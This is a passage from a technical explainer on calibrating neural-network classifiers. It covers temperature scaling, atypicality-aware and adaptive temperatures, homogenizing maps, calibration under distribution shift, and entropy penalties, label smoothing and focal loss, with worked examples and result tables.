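Developers usually choose T by running the trained network on held-out labelled examples (the calibration set) and finding the temperature with the lowest NLL. Guo and colleagues used the same validation data that developers use to tune training settings, and assumed it came from the same distribution as the test data.

Temperature is easiest to fit in terms of β = 1/T, which multiplies the logits and so plays the same role as the scale s in training. On one example with label y, the slope of the loss with respect to β is m − z_y, where m is the mean logit under the tempered probabilities and z_y is the logit of the labelled class. The second derivative is the variance of the logits under the same probabilities, which is never negative. The average loss is therefore convex in 1/T, so a search can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't also a global one. The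 loss is not convex in T, because it levels off at log K as T grows. Guo and colleagues needed about ten steps of a standard optimiser, which took a fraction of a second.

Temperature-scaling software can still fail to find the best temperature. In *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) ran several implementations in 1,365 experiments on tabular data. Guo and colleagues' original code increased the average log loss by 0.028 because it did not always converge, while another implementation reduced it by 0.015. Guo and colleagues' code has since been corrected.

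At the best temperature, the slopes average zero over the calibration set, so the average logit of the labelled class, z_y, equals the average of m. The loss on one example minus the entropy of its prediction is (m − z_y) / T, so the average loss equals the average predicted entropy. Guo and colleagues saw this on CIFAR-100, where the two averages coincided after scaling at every stage of training. The fitted temperature rose during training because the unscaled entropy kept falling.

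The fit matches only this one average, so average confidence may still differ from accuracy. One can instead choose the temperature that makes the two equal, a method called expectation consistency, which Mattei and Loureiro describe as competitive with the usual fit. Either match can fail within a subgroup of the inputs.

Suppose a two-class network gives every photograph a gap of 3 between its logits, and therefore a confidence of 0.953. It classifies 95% of daytime photographs correctly but only 60% of night-time ones, and 90% of the calibration photographs are from the daytime. Overall accuracy is 91.5%, so the best temperature is 1.26, which lowers every confidence to 0.915. The average loss and average entropy are then both 0.29, as they must be at the best temperature, but the loss is 0.21 on daytime photographs and 1.04 on night-time ones. The daytime predictions were almost perfectly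 calibrated before scaling and are now underconfident by 3.5 percentage points, while the night-time predictions are still overconfident by 31.5 points. Using a separate temperature for each group would help only if the user could tell the groups apart.

A developer can fit a temperature to a two-class classifier without seeing its probabilities. Plaud and colleagues constructed an estimate of the loss that needs only one yes-or-no answer per labelled example, namely whether the hidden probability exceeds a randomly chosen threshold. The estimate's expected value equals the ordinary loss, but it has extra random error, which is greatest when the classifier makes many confident mistakes.

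### When the calibration set contains no errors

If the network classifies every calibration example correctly, lowering T always reduces the loss, just as widening the gaps between logits does in training once a network fits all its examples. The best temperature therefore tends to zero, and the scaled network's confidence in every answer approaches 100%.

Complete certainty would be right if the network never made mistakes, but a small calibration set may contain no mistakes even if the network makes some. A classifier that is right 98% of the time has a 13% chance of making no errors on 100 examples. A single error changes the fitted temperature substantially. With two classes and a logit gap of 3 on every example, the best temperature is 0.77 with two errors in 100 and 0.65 with one, and it falls towards zero with none.

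Mattei and Loureiro suggest requiring T to be at least 1, so that scaling can never increase confidence. This protects against the failure but also prevents temperature scaling from correcting underconfident networks, such as the recent ImageNet models that Hekler and colleagues tested. Berta and colleagues instead used mild Laplace smoothing in their 2025 experiments. This standard method keeps estimated probabilities away from 0 and 1 when a sample contains no counterexamples.

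### Origins of the method

According to Mattei and Loureiro, the first known use of temperature scaling was in 1958, when the statistician David Cox multiplied the log-odds of two-class predictions by a fitted β to test their calibration. Calibrated predictions should give a β of 1. A β between 0 and 1 corresponds to a temperature above 1 and means that the probabilities vary too much, so the classifier is overconfident. Medical researchers still use versions of this test.

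In 1999 John Platt fitted a multiplier a and an offset b to the scores of support vector machines, an earlier type of classifier that does not produce probabilities. His method, now called Platt scaling, gives the first class a probability of σ(az + b), where z is the score. Matrix scaling extends it to many classes, and temperature scaling keeps only the multiplier.

The name "temperature" comes from statistical physics, where the same formula gives the probability that a system at temperature T is in a state with energy −z. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues popularised softmax with a temperature in 2015, in work on distillation, which trains a small network to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Guo and colleagues used the method to calibrate neural networks in 2017, and wrote that they knew of no earlier use for calibration.

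### How well it repaired calibration

Guo and colleagues compared temperature scaling with several alternatives on image and text classifiers. Two of these, histogram binning and isotonic regression, don't rescale the logits. Histogram binning sorts the predictions into bins and replaces the probabilities in each bin with the observed frequency. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. The table gives the ECE, measured with 15 bins, for eight of their 19 experiments. Birds contains photographs of 200 species, 20 News and Reuters contain news articles, and SST contains film reviews.

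| Data and network | Unscaled | Temperature | Matrix | Histogram binning | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 0.0460 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0058 | 0.0081 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 0.1653 | 0.0126 | 0.2549 | 0.0266 | 0.0499 |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet | 0.0485 | 0.0202 | 0.1324 | 0.0648 | 0.0235 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 0.0548 | 0.0186 | did not converge | 0.0436 | 0.0477 |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 0.0919 | 0.0185 | 0.2113 | 0.0434 | 0.0522 |
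| 20 News, averaging network | 0.0802 | 0.0411 | 0.0910 | 0.0360 | 0.0552 |
| Reuters, averaging network | 0.0085 | 0.0091 | 0.0158 | 0.0175 | 0.0115 |
| SST (two classes), TreeLSTM | 0.0663 | 0.0184 | 0.0184 | 0.0193 | 0.0165 |

Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, removed more than 90% of the measured calibration error of the CIFAR-100 ResNet. It had the lowest ECE in 10 of the 15 image experiments and came close to the lowest in the other five. It never had the lowest ECE on text, and on Reuters it slightly raised an ECE that was already below 0.01, though it still lowered NLL.

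ECE alone makes histogram binning look better than it was. Binning raised the ImageNet network's error rate from 22% to 48%, while temperature scaling left it unchanged. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet, temperature scaling cut NLL from 1.50 to 1.04, but binning cut it only to 1.44.

Matrix scaling includes temperature scaling as a special case, so its poor results must come from fitting too many parameters to too few examples. With 100 classes it has 10,100 parameters, and Guo and colleagues had 5,000 CIFAR-100 images to fit them. Matrix scaling raised the ResNet's error rate from 28% to 39%. Vector scaling produced almost the same multiplier for every class, so it behaved much like temperature scaling. Guo and colleagues concluded that simple corrections work best for miscalibrated neural networks.

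Later results qualify this conclusion, because a single temperature was nearly enough for a deep ResNet but not for the older LeNet. Structured matrix scaling, introduced by Berta and colleagues in 2025, applies a temperature and then fits a matrix, with penalties that increase with the number of parameters and decrease with the number of calibration examples. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet-110, it reduced log loss by 0.608, compared with 0.602 for temperature scaling, while matrix scaling without penalties increased log loss by 35. On LeNet, it reduced log loss by 0.273, about twice the 0.134 from temperature scaling.

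*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of calibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments. It ranked them by improvement in Brier score, because ECE favours binning and ignores any loss of useful information. Structured matrix scaling ranked first overall on problems with more than two classes. In the 20 multiclass image experiments, it beat about 95% of the competing methods on average, though this figure doesn't measure by how much. Ordinary matrix scaling barely improved on temperature scaling. On two-class problems with older tabular models, no method consistently beat leaving the probabilities unchanged.

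Temperature scaling remains a strong default when calibration data are scarce or the predicted classes must not change. Its good average results are consistent with the limits of the fitting procedure, because Guo and colleagues tested on data from the same distribution as their calibration sets and averaged ECE over each whole test set.

### Using a temperature during training

A temperature applied after training changes only the final probabilities, but the network can adjust to one applied during training. If the loss divides the logits by 3, the network can make its logits three times as large and produce the same probabilities as before. For example, it might learn logits of 18, 9 and 0, which give a confidence of 0.95 at T = 3. If the developer then removes the temperature, the confidence rises to 0.9999. *Softmax Tempering for Training Neural Machine Translation Models* (2020) describes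 how training at a high temperature and then removing it gives sharper outputs than ordinary training. To soften the final predictions, a developer has to apply the temperature after the weights are fixed.

Training at a different temperature changes how the network learns. Agarwala, Pennington and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Temperature check*, using the inverse temperature β. A smaller β weakens both the training signal that reaches the logits and the effect of any change in the logits on the output, so early in training the learning rate is effectively multiplied by β². Even when the learning rate is adjusted to correct for this, networks with a small β spend less time in the early phase of training, when they behave almost like linear models.

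Agarwala and colleagues trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with the logits multiplied by β, the inverse of the temperature. By the end of training, the scaled logits on the training data usually reached a similar size whatever the value of β, but accuracy on new images still varied considerably. The best β was about 10 with batch normalisation and about 0.01 without it, equivalent to temperatures of 0.1 and 100. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a β of 0.3 raised accuracy from 76.51% to 77.37%. Because final confidence hardly differed, Agarwala and colleagues attributed the differences in accuracy to the course of training and not to lower confidence. Very small values of β also made training less stable.

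The temperature can also change which features the network learns. *Unpacking Softmax* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2025) found that networks trained at a high temperature rapidly enlarge their logits, which offsets the temperature. They do this mainly by strengthening a few directions inside the network, so the logits for different images vary in fewer independent ways. A ResNet-50 trained normally on a 100-class subset of ImageNet used 99 independent directions, while one trained at a high temperature used 27.

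Networks trained at high temperature were better at recognising unfamiliar images. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC for distinguishing its test images from CIFAR-10 images rose from 0.64 to 0.77. This score came from NECO, a detection method that uses the network's internal features, so the improvement does not show that softmax confidence became more reliable. The final layers of high-temperature networks also kept less of the information needed to classify images from other datasets. Temperature scaling after training does not change the internal features, so it has neither effect.

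## Atypical inputs: one temperature for all, or one for each

A single temperature can worsen calibration on common inputs and still leave rare ones overconfident, as in the example of daytime and night-time photographs. To study this, Yuksekgonul and colleagues scored each input by how poorly the training data represent it, then compared calibration on typical and atypical inputs.

### Scoring atypicality

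The score comes from the network's last hidden layer, whose outputs (called features) the final layer turns into logits. For each class, the researchers fitted a Gaussian distribution to the features of that class's training examples. Each Gaussian has its own centre, but they all share one covariance matrix, because estimating a separate matrix for every class would take far more data. The atypicality of an input x is then

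a(x) = −max_y log P(x | y)

where P(x | y) is the density of class y's Gaussian at the features of x. The score is low if x lies close to the centre of any class and high if it lies far from all of them. It measures something different from confidence. An image that resembles two well-represented classes can be typical and still get a low confidence, while a picture of a toy hog, in one of the researchers' examples, was atypical but got a high one.

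For datasets with rare classes, they scored the class instead of the input, using the negative logarithm of the class's share of the training data. For a language model, they used the negative log probability of the prompt. Replacing the Gaussians with the average distance to the five nearest training examples changed the numbers slightly but not the overall pattern.

### Lower accuracy at the same confidence

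The experiments covered three settings. In the first, the classes were balanced, and the models were ResNets on ImageNet, a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the text model RoBERTa on judging whether one sentence follows from another. In the second, some classes had far fewer training images than others. In the third, the language model Alpaca 7B classified film reviews, questions and news articles.

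Yuksekgonul and colleagues sorted inputs by confidence and atypicality. Among inputs with similar confidence, the classifier was less accurate on the atypical ones, and therefore more overconfident. A confidence of 0.9 is thus weaker evidence of a correct answer on a rare input than on a common one. A correction that uses only confidence cannot remove this difference, because it treats the two inputs identically.

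Calibration was sometimes much worse on atypical inputs. On CIFAR-100, ECE before temperature scaling was 0.007 for the most typical fifth of the images and 0.371 for the most atypical fifth. On film reviews, Alpaca's accuracy fell from 88.7% for the most typical quarter of the prompts to 75.6% for the most atypical quarter, and its ECE rose from 0.023 to 0.063. Its ECE rose less steadily on the other two text tasks.

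Prediction sets, which list several possible classes instead of one, had a similar weakness. The researchers set two standard methods to include the right class 95% of the time for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Both methods met the target overall but missed it on atypical images and on low-confidence ones. Using a separate threshold for each of 36 groups, defined by confidence and atypicality, made the sets more reliable for these images. The average set shrank from 21.3 classes to 15.6 with one method but grew from 4.2 to 9.1 with the other.

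### A theorem for logistic regression

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also proved that overconfidence rises with atypicality in a simple model. Like Bai and colleagues, they assumed that labels come from a logistic model with true weights w\*, inputs are Gaussian with identity covariance, training is unpenalised, and the ratio d/n is small and fixed. They also assumed that w\* has a small norm.

In this model, the atypicality of an input x is ‖x‖²/2, so inputs further from the centre of the data are more atypical. By the theorem, if the inputs are divided into equal groups by atypicality, average confidence is at least as high as accuracy in every group, and the gap is strictly larger in each group than in the adjacent, more typical one.

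The proof relies on the earlier result that excess confidence depends on the size of the fitted logit, and increases with it for logits between −1 and 1. The fitted logit is ŵ·x, so inputs far from the centre tend to have larger logits and more overconfidence. The theorem therefore compares groups with different confidence, and doesn't explain the experimental finding that atypical inputs are less accurate than typical ones at the same confidence.

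The predicted differences can also be small. In 100 dimensions, the standard deviation of ‖x‖ is only about 7% of its mean, so the most typical and most atypical groups get logits of similar size.

### Why rare inputs need a higher temperature

With two classes and the same logit gap g on every input, the best temperature is g / log(a / (1 − a)), where a is the accuracy. If two groups have the same gap, the less accurate one needs the higher temperature. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fitted a separate temperature to each atypicality group and found that the temperature rose steadily with atypicality.

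Suppose that 80% of a hospital's images are typical and 20% are atypical. The network gives typical images a gap of 4 and classifies 97% of them correctly. It gives atypical images a gap of 3 but classifies only 75% of them correctly. The best shared temperature is 1.42, while the best separate temperatures are 1.15 for typical images and 2.73 for atypical ones.

| | Unscaled | Shared temperature | Separate temperatures |
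|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence on typical images (accuracy 0.97) | 0.982 | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| Confidence on atypical images (accuracy 0.75) | 0.953 | 0.892 | 0.750 |
| NLL over all images | 0.270 | 0.243 | 0.220 |

The shared temperature improves the overall NLL, but it is too high for the typical images and too low for the atypical ones. On typical images, the classifier goes from 1.2 percentage points overconfident to 2.7 points underconfident. On atypical images, it is still overconfident by 14 points, down from 20.

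Separate temperatures can also change which inputs receive the highest confidence. For example, before scaling, an atypical image with a gap of 4 has a confidence of 0.98, and a typical image with a gap of 3 has 0.95. The separate temperatures above reduce these to 0.81 and 0.93, which reverses their order. A shared temperature cannot do this in a two-class problem. A temperature that varies with the input can therefore lower confidence selectively, provided that it is higher on the inputs where confidence should be reduced.

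### Letting the temperature depend on atypicality

Yuksekgonul and colleagues turned this into a method called atypicality-aware recalibration. It replaces the single temperature with a function of atypicality and adds a correction Sₖ for each class k:

log p′ₖ(x) = φ(a(x)) · log pₖ(x) + Sₖ + constant

φ(a) = c₀ + c₁a + c₂a²

The multiplier φ acts as 1/T, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. When φ is small, the network's own probabilities have little effect on the output, which approaches a fixed distribution over the classes that depends only on the corrections.

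To use the method, a developer runs the training data through the network and fits the Gaussians to the resulting features. The developer then calculates the atypicality of every calibration example, standardises the scores, and finds the three c values and K class corrections that minimise NLL on the labelled calibration set. For ImageNet this means fitting 1,003 numbers, which takes under a minute on an ordinary processor once the features and logits are available.

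The table shows ECE for the most typical and most atypical fifths of the test data. In the last row, the training data had unbalanced classes, and the fifths contain the most common and the rarest classes.

| Network and data | Typical: unscaled | Typical: one T | Typical: aware | Atypical: unscaled | Atypical: one T | Atypical: aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.054 | 0.033 | 0.017 |
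| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.029 | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0.084 | 0.037 | 0.026 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.142 | 0.073 | 0.041 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.371 | 0.105 | 0.109 |
| ResNeXt-50, unbalanced ImageNet | 0.019 | 0.073 | 0.013 | 0.324 | 0.230 | 0.082 |

A single temperature reduced ECE on the most atypical fifth in every row, but increased it on the most typical fifth in four of the five. The harm to typical inputs depends partly on the measure of atypicality. With nearest-neighbour distances, a single temperature slightly reduced ResNet-18's ECE on the most typical fifth, from 0.025 to 0.020, but increased it on the next two fifths. The atypicality-aware method corrected both problems in several rows, but on CIFAR-100 it was no better than a single temperature.

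The class corrections can change the predicted class, which no temperature can do. On unbalanced ImageNet, they raised accuracy on the rarest fifth of the classes from 11% to 32% and lowered it on the most common fifth from 72% to 63%. Average accuracy over the five groups rose from 44% to 50%. The calibration and test sets, unlike the training set, had equal numbers of each class, so the corrections could undo the network's bias towards common classes. The temperature methods in the comparison had no such corrections, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from using atypicality.

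The same doubt applies to the researchers' study of skin conditions. They trained ResNets to sort 16,577 clinical photographs into nine types, and compared their method with a single temperature and with a separate temperature for each group of skin tones. Their method did not use skin tone, but its accuracy on its worst skin-tone group was still 69%, while neither temperature method exceeded 63% on any group. Its highest ECE for any group was 0.072, close to the other methods' lowest, 0.062.

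The researchers suggested that some skin-tone groups were too small to fit a temperature well, since the calibration set had only 555 images of the darkest tones and 131 of unknown tone. But about 66% of the photographs showed inflammatory conditions, so labelling every photograph "inflammatory" would be more accurate than using the temperature-scaled networks. Class corrections that favoured the most common class could account for much of the gain in accuracy.

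On inputs far outside the calibration set, the quadratic φ can fail badly. Suppose the fit gives φ(a) = 0.8 − 0.3a + 0.05a², where a counts standard deviations above the average calibration example. The temperature rises from 1.25 for an average input to 2.5 for one with a = 2, as intended. But at a = 10 it is 0.36, which makes the output sharper than with no scaling. If c₂ is negative, φ eventually becomes negative as a grows, and the order of the network's class probabilities reverses. A developer could avoid both failures by holding φ constant beyond the range of the calibration data.

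### Learning the temperature

*Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (Joy, Pinto and colleagues, 2022) trains a small network to choose the temperature for each input. A variational autoencoder, a network that learns to describe its input with a few numbers and reconstruct it from them, first compresses the classifier's features. Each class has its own Gaussian in the compressed space. The small network takes the log-likelihood of the compressed features under each Gaussian and outputs a temperature.

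Both parts learn from labelled data that the classifier has not trained on, and training takes under a minute for most datasets. The data must be separate because a trained classifier makes almost no errors on its own training examples, and the best temperature falls towards zero when there are no errors. Held-out data include errors, so the temperature network can learn in which regions they are common.

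The table compares ECE on ordinary test images and on versions with 15 kinds of synthetic corruption, such as noise and fog. All three classifiers used cross-entropy.

| Network and images | Accuracy | Unscaled | One temperature | Learned temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 96% | 0.022 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| The same, corrupted | 75% | 0.157 | 0.122 | 0.120 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 93% | 0.038 | 0.014 | 0.011 |
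| The same, corrupted | 71% | 0.185 | 0.127 | 0.109 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 81% | 0.058 | 0.038 | 0.030 |
| The same, corrupted | 52% | 0.186 | 0.123 | 0.122 |

On ordinary images, the learned temperature reduced ECE by about a fifth compared with a single temperature. On corrupted images, it brought a similar improvement for the ResNet-50 but almost none for the wide ResNets. Calibration remained poor on all the corrupted sets.

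The temperatures were mostly sensible. They tended to be higher for animals than for vehicles and other objects, and they rose when Joy and colleagues moved the features from the average automobile towards the average bird. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, wrong predictions got higher temperatures than right ones. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected and harder test set, temperatures were higher overall but no longer distinguished wrong predictions from right ones.

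Flexibility also makes the fit less dependable. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared this method with their own and found that the two performed similarly on balanced data, although the learned version has millions of parameters. In one set of ten runs with a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, however, the learned version's average ECE on the most atypical fifth of inputs was 0.079, with a standard error of 0.045, compared with 0.030 for a single temperature. The large standard error suggests that a few runs were very poorly calibrated. When inputs are unlike the calibration set, they are unfamiliar to the temperature network too, and its training does not guarantee that it will assign them a high temperature.

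### Compressing high logits more

A third approach uses only the logits. Qian, Liang and Adams (2025), in *Extending Temperature Scaling with Homogenizing Maps*, replaced division by a temperature with a curve that compresses high logits more than low ones. They apply the same function g to every logit:

g(z) = −(c / a) log(1 + exp(−a(z − b)))

The slope of g is close to c for logits far below b and approaches zero for logits far above it. The parameter a controls how abruptly the slope changes. If c is at most 1, the slope always lies between 0 and 1, so g preserves the order of the classes and shrinks every gap between their logits. Qian and colleagues call such a function homogenizing and prove that it never raises confidence or lowers entropy on any input, however unfamiliar. Neither of the two previous methods has this guarantee.

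Unlike a temperature, g can give different confidences to two inputs with the same logit gap. With a = 1, b = 10 and c = 0.5, logits of 12 and 8 have a gap of 1.0 after g is applied, and a confidence of 0.73. Logits of 6 and 2 have a gap of 1.99 and a confidence of 0.88, almost exactly what a temperature of 2 would give. The results differ because g depends on the overall height of the logits, which normally has no effect on softmax.

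Qian and colleagues compared three versions on five networks trained on CIFAR-100, fitting each on 8,000 labelled images and testing it on 2,000. The first version fixes c at 1. The second fits an ordinary temperature T and sets c to 1/T, so that every gap shrinks at least as much as under temperature scaling. The third leaves c free. All three had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on every network, but leaving c free brought no further gain.

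The versions differed more on images from outside the training classes. The researchers tested each on photographs of house numbers, on which a CIFAR-100 classifier should be as unsure as possible. Temperature scaling raised average entropy by 0.42 to 1.10, depending on the network (the maximum possible entropy is 4.61). The version with c = 1/T raised it slightly more. The version with free c lowered entropy on more than half of the house numbers for two of the networks, because its fitted curve had a slope above 1 in places.

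The version with c = 1/T separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones about as well as temperature scaling, but no better. It lowered confidence further on both kinds of image and was slightly more prone to underconfidence on the familiar ones. The curve can lower confidence more on unfamiliar inputs only if their logits differ suitably in height from those of familiar inputs. It offers some protection very far from the training data, where the logits of a ReLU network can grow without limit. If two or more logits grow towards plus infinity, g brings them all to the same ceiling and confidence ends up at one half or less, but if only one does, confidence can still approach 1.

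### When the data change after calibration

A temperature fitted on familiar data is usually too low once the data shift. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues made an early large comparison of calibration methods under shift. According to Minderer and colleagues' summary, accuracy and calibration both worsened as the shift increased, and methods that improved calibration on familiar data did not necessarily improve it on shifted data.

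Minderer and colleagues fitted the temperature on 10,000 clean ImageNet validation images and tested it on corrupted versions of the other 40,000, with 15 types of corruption at five strengths. They also calculated which temperature would have been best for the corrupted images. For most networks, the best temperature was slightly above 1 on clean images and rose as the corruption became stronger. A temperature fitted on clean images therefore corrected too little of the overconfidence on corrupted ones, and ECE after scaling generally rose with the strength of the corruption. It rose more slowly for Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers than for the other network families.

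The EfficientNet-NoisyStudent networks were underconfident on clean images, so they needed a temperature below 1. Scaling removed the underconfidence that had partly offset the effect of corruption, and their calibration then worsened with corruption, as it did for the other networks. The same could happen to the underconfident ImageNet networks in the 2025 study *Beyond Overconfidence*, since fitting a temperature on ordinary images would make their predictions more confident.

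Changes between hospitals can be as damaging as synthetic corruption. Hekler, Brinker and Buettner, in *Test Time Augmentation Meets Post-hoc Calibration* (2023), trained networks to tell melanomas from harmless moles on images from Barcelona, Vienna and Queensland. They fitted a temperature on 1,000 images from the same sources, then tested the networks on 830 images from New York. An unscaled ResNet-34 made 666 predictions with confidence above 0.95, but only 74% of these were correct. Scaling reduced the number of predictions above 0.95 to 130, of which 84% were correct, so the network was still overconfident on these images.

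Accuracy above the threshold was higher because fewer predictions passed it, not because they were ranked better. With the threshold lowered to 0.70, 676 of the scaled network's predictions passed and 74% of those were correct, nearly the same as for the unscaled network at 0.95.

The mix of classes also differed, with melanomas in half of the training and calibration images but only 26% of the New York images. A classifier that always predicted "harmless" would have been right on 74% of the New York images, compared with about 71% for the ResNet-34. Fitting class corrections on the original calibration set would not have fixed this mismatch, because that set did not reflect the New York mix.

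To address this, the researchers averaged the logits over the original image and four copies with small changes, such as in rotation or brightness, before applying the temperature. At a threshold of 0.75, the scaled network kept 612 predictions with or without averaging, but averaging raised the accuracy of the kept predictions from 74.8% to 77.1%. Averaging can do this because it changes the logits themselves, which can correct some predictions and reorder others.

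## Entropy penalties and label smoothing during training

A developer can also change how the network learns by adding a term to the training loss that penalizes near-certain outputs. The idea came from reinforcement learning, where researchers had long rewarded high entropy to stop a program from settling too early on one action. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* that they knew of no earlier test of the idea on large networks trained with labels.

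### The loss and its gradient

For one example with label y, their loss is

L = −log p_y − βH(p)

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The second subtracts the entropy of the output, multiplied by a weight β, so spreading the probability lowers the loss. The entropy responds to each logit as follows:

∂H/∂zᵢ = pᵢ(−log pᵢ − H)

Entropy H is the average of −log pᵢ under the predicted probabilities, and −log pᵢ is larger for less probable classes. Raising a class's logit increases H if its −log pᵢ is greater than H, and lowers H if it is smaller, as it is for the top class. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the slopes of H with respect to each logit are −0.28, 0.14 and 0.14. If the first class is the labelled one, cross-entropy pushes its logit up with a strength of 0.33. With β = 1, the penalty pushes it down with a strength of 0.28, leaving a net upward push of 0.05.

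Pereyra and colleagues wanted networks to learn quickly at first and to resist overfitting later. One way to do this is to increase β as training goes on, which they called annealing. Another is to penalise only outputs whose entropy is below a threshold Γ:

L = −log p_y + β max(0, Γ − H)

The paper prints a minus sign before β, which would reward low entropy. In early experiments, the threshold made training converge faster. The version without the threshold usually did about as well, so most of the paper's results use it.

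### A finite target for every example

Cross-entropy alone keeps widening the gap between the labelled class's logit and the others. The penalty stops this. Suppose that the network can produce any logits for one training example. Nothing distinguishes the unlabelled classes from each other, so at the lowest loss they share the remaining probability equally, and a single gap g separates the labelled class's logit from all the rest. If p is the labelled class's probability, its entropy slope simplifies to −p(1 − p)g. Cross-entropy pushes the logit up with strength 1 − p, and the penalty pulls it down with strength βp(1 − p)g. The two forces balance when

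g = 1 / (βp)

The gap also equals log((K − 1)p / (1 − p)). This expression rises with p while 1/(βp) falls, so the two are equal at exactly one value of p. The table gives this value for several settings. The last row is for label smoothing, a related method explained below.

| Training loss | 10 classes | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.996 | 0.968 |
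| Entropy penalty, β = 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Entropy penalty, β = 1 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.901 | 0.900 |

With ten classes, β = 0.1 limits the gap to about 10, which is narrower than the average of 14.2 in Chidambaram and Ge's CIFAR-10 network but still allows near-certainty. β = 1 limits it to 2.1. The same β has a much stronger effect with more classes because the maximum entropy is higher, so a weight that suits one dataset may not suit another.

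The target confidence is the same for every example, whether it is a clear photograph of a cat or a barely recognisable one, and it doesn't depend on the network's accuracy on new data. With β = 1, training would push a ten-class network towards a confidence of 0.48 on its training examples even if it classified 99% of new inputs correctly. An entropy threshold limits this underconfidence. With the same β and Γ = 0.5, the penalty switches off once the entropy reaches 0.5, and confidence settles at 0.91.

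### Label smoothing

Label smoothing, which Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced in 2015, changes the training targets instead of adding a term to the loss. It gives the labelled class a target of 1 − α + α/K and every other class a target of α/K, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01. The loss is the cross-entropy against these targets, and for a single example it is lowest when the output matches them.

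Pereyra and colleagues showed that label smoothing and the entropy penalty differ mainly in the direction of a Kullback–Leibler divergence. Write u for the uniform distribution, which gives every class 1/K. The divergence of the output from u is log K − H(p), so the entropy penalty is the same as adding β times this divergence:

−log p_y + β KL(p‖u)

Label smoothing, up to a constant and an overall scale, reverses the two distributions:

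−log p_y + (α / (1 − α)) KL(u‖p)

(The 2017 paper has a minus sign here too where there should be a plus.) The direction of the KL divergence matters most for improbable classes, because KL(u‖p) grows without limit as any class's probability approaches zero, while KL(p‖u) never exceeds log K.

Pereyra and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a BMW. A good network should assign "Audi" a much higher probability than "carrot", perhaps 10⁻³ against 10⁻⁹. If "BMW", "Audi" and "carrot" are the only classes, raising "carrot" to 10⁻⁶ reduces the label-smoothing loss by 0.23 at α = 0.1, but reduces the entropy-penalty loss by less than 0.00001 at β = 0.1. Label smoothing therefore strongly pushes the network to give all wrong classes the same probability, even absurd ones, while the entropy penalty hardly affects classes that are already very improbable.

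Label smoothing also has a simple form in terms of logits. Its loss equals

−log p_y + α(z_y − z̄)

where z̄ is the average of all the logits. It charges a fixed price for each unit by which the labelled class's logit exceeds the average. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) gives a similar account, in which label smoothing acts as a linear penalty on the distances between logits.

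### Focal loss

Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy of each example by (1 − p)^γ, where p is again the labelled class's probability and γ is a positive constant. Examples whose labelled class already has a high probability therefore contribute very little to the loss. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues proposed using it for calibration in 2020. In Wang's two-class example, a network trained with γ = 5 was much better calibrated than one trained with cross-entropy, and nearly as accurate (83.4% against 83.8%).

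Its connection with entropy comes from an inequality. If γ is at least 1, then (1 − p)^γ is at least 1 − γp. Multiplying both sides by −log p gives

focal loss ≥ −log p + γp log p ≥ −log p − γH

The last step holds because entropy is a sum of non-negative terms, and −p log p is one of them. Focal loss is therefore an upper bound on cross-entropy with an entropy penalty of weight γ. *FedLAS* (2026) describes the entropy penalty and label smoothing as raising entropy explicitly, and focal loss as doing so implicitly.

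However, the bound is loose, and focal loss sets no finite target for the logits. For an example with a fixed label, the loss is still lowest at p = 1, but focal loss weakens the gradient towards that point. At p = 0.9 and γ = 3, the gradient on the logits is about 260 times smaller than with cross-entropy, so a network may finish training long before its confidence becomes extreme.

The losses also differ when the label is truly uncertain. Suppose a network is trained on unlimited examples of a two-class input, and the more likely class is correct 70%, 90% or 100% of the time. The table gives the output with the lowest average loss in each case.

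| True probability | Cross-entropy | Entropy penalty, β = 0.5 | Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | Focal loss, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Cross-entropy is a proper loss, so minimising it gives the true probabilities. Horowitz and Gal (2026), in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, point out that label smoothing and focal loss are not proper. The entropy penalty isn't either. With unlimited data, all three would make a perfectly calibrated classifier underconfident. They can improve calibration in practice because a real network trained on limited data is usually overconfident, and the two errors partly cancel. How well they cancel depends on how heavily the smoothing, focal term or penalty is weighted.

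### The first experiments measured accuracy

Pereyra and colleagues treated the penalty as a way to reduce overfitting. They tested it on images, text and speech. They reported error rates, perplexity (the exponential of the average NLL per word) and BLEU, which scores a translation by its overlap with human translations. The baselines in the table used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, except the newspaper speech network, which used other regularisation.

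| Task and measure | Baseline | Label smoothing | Entropy penalty | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
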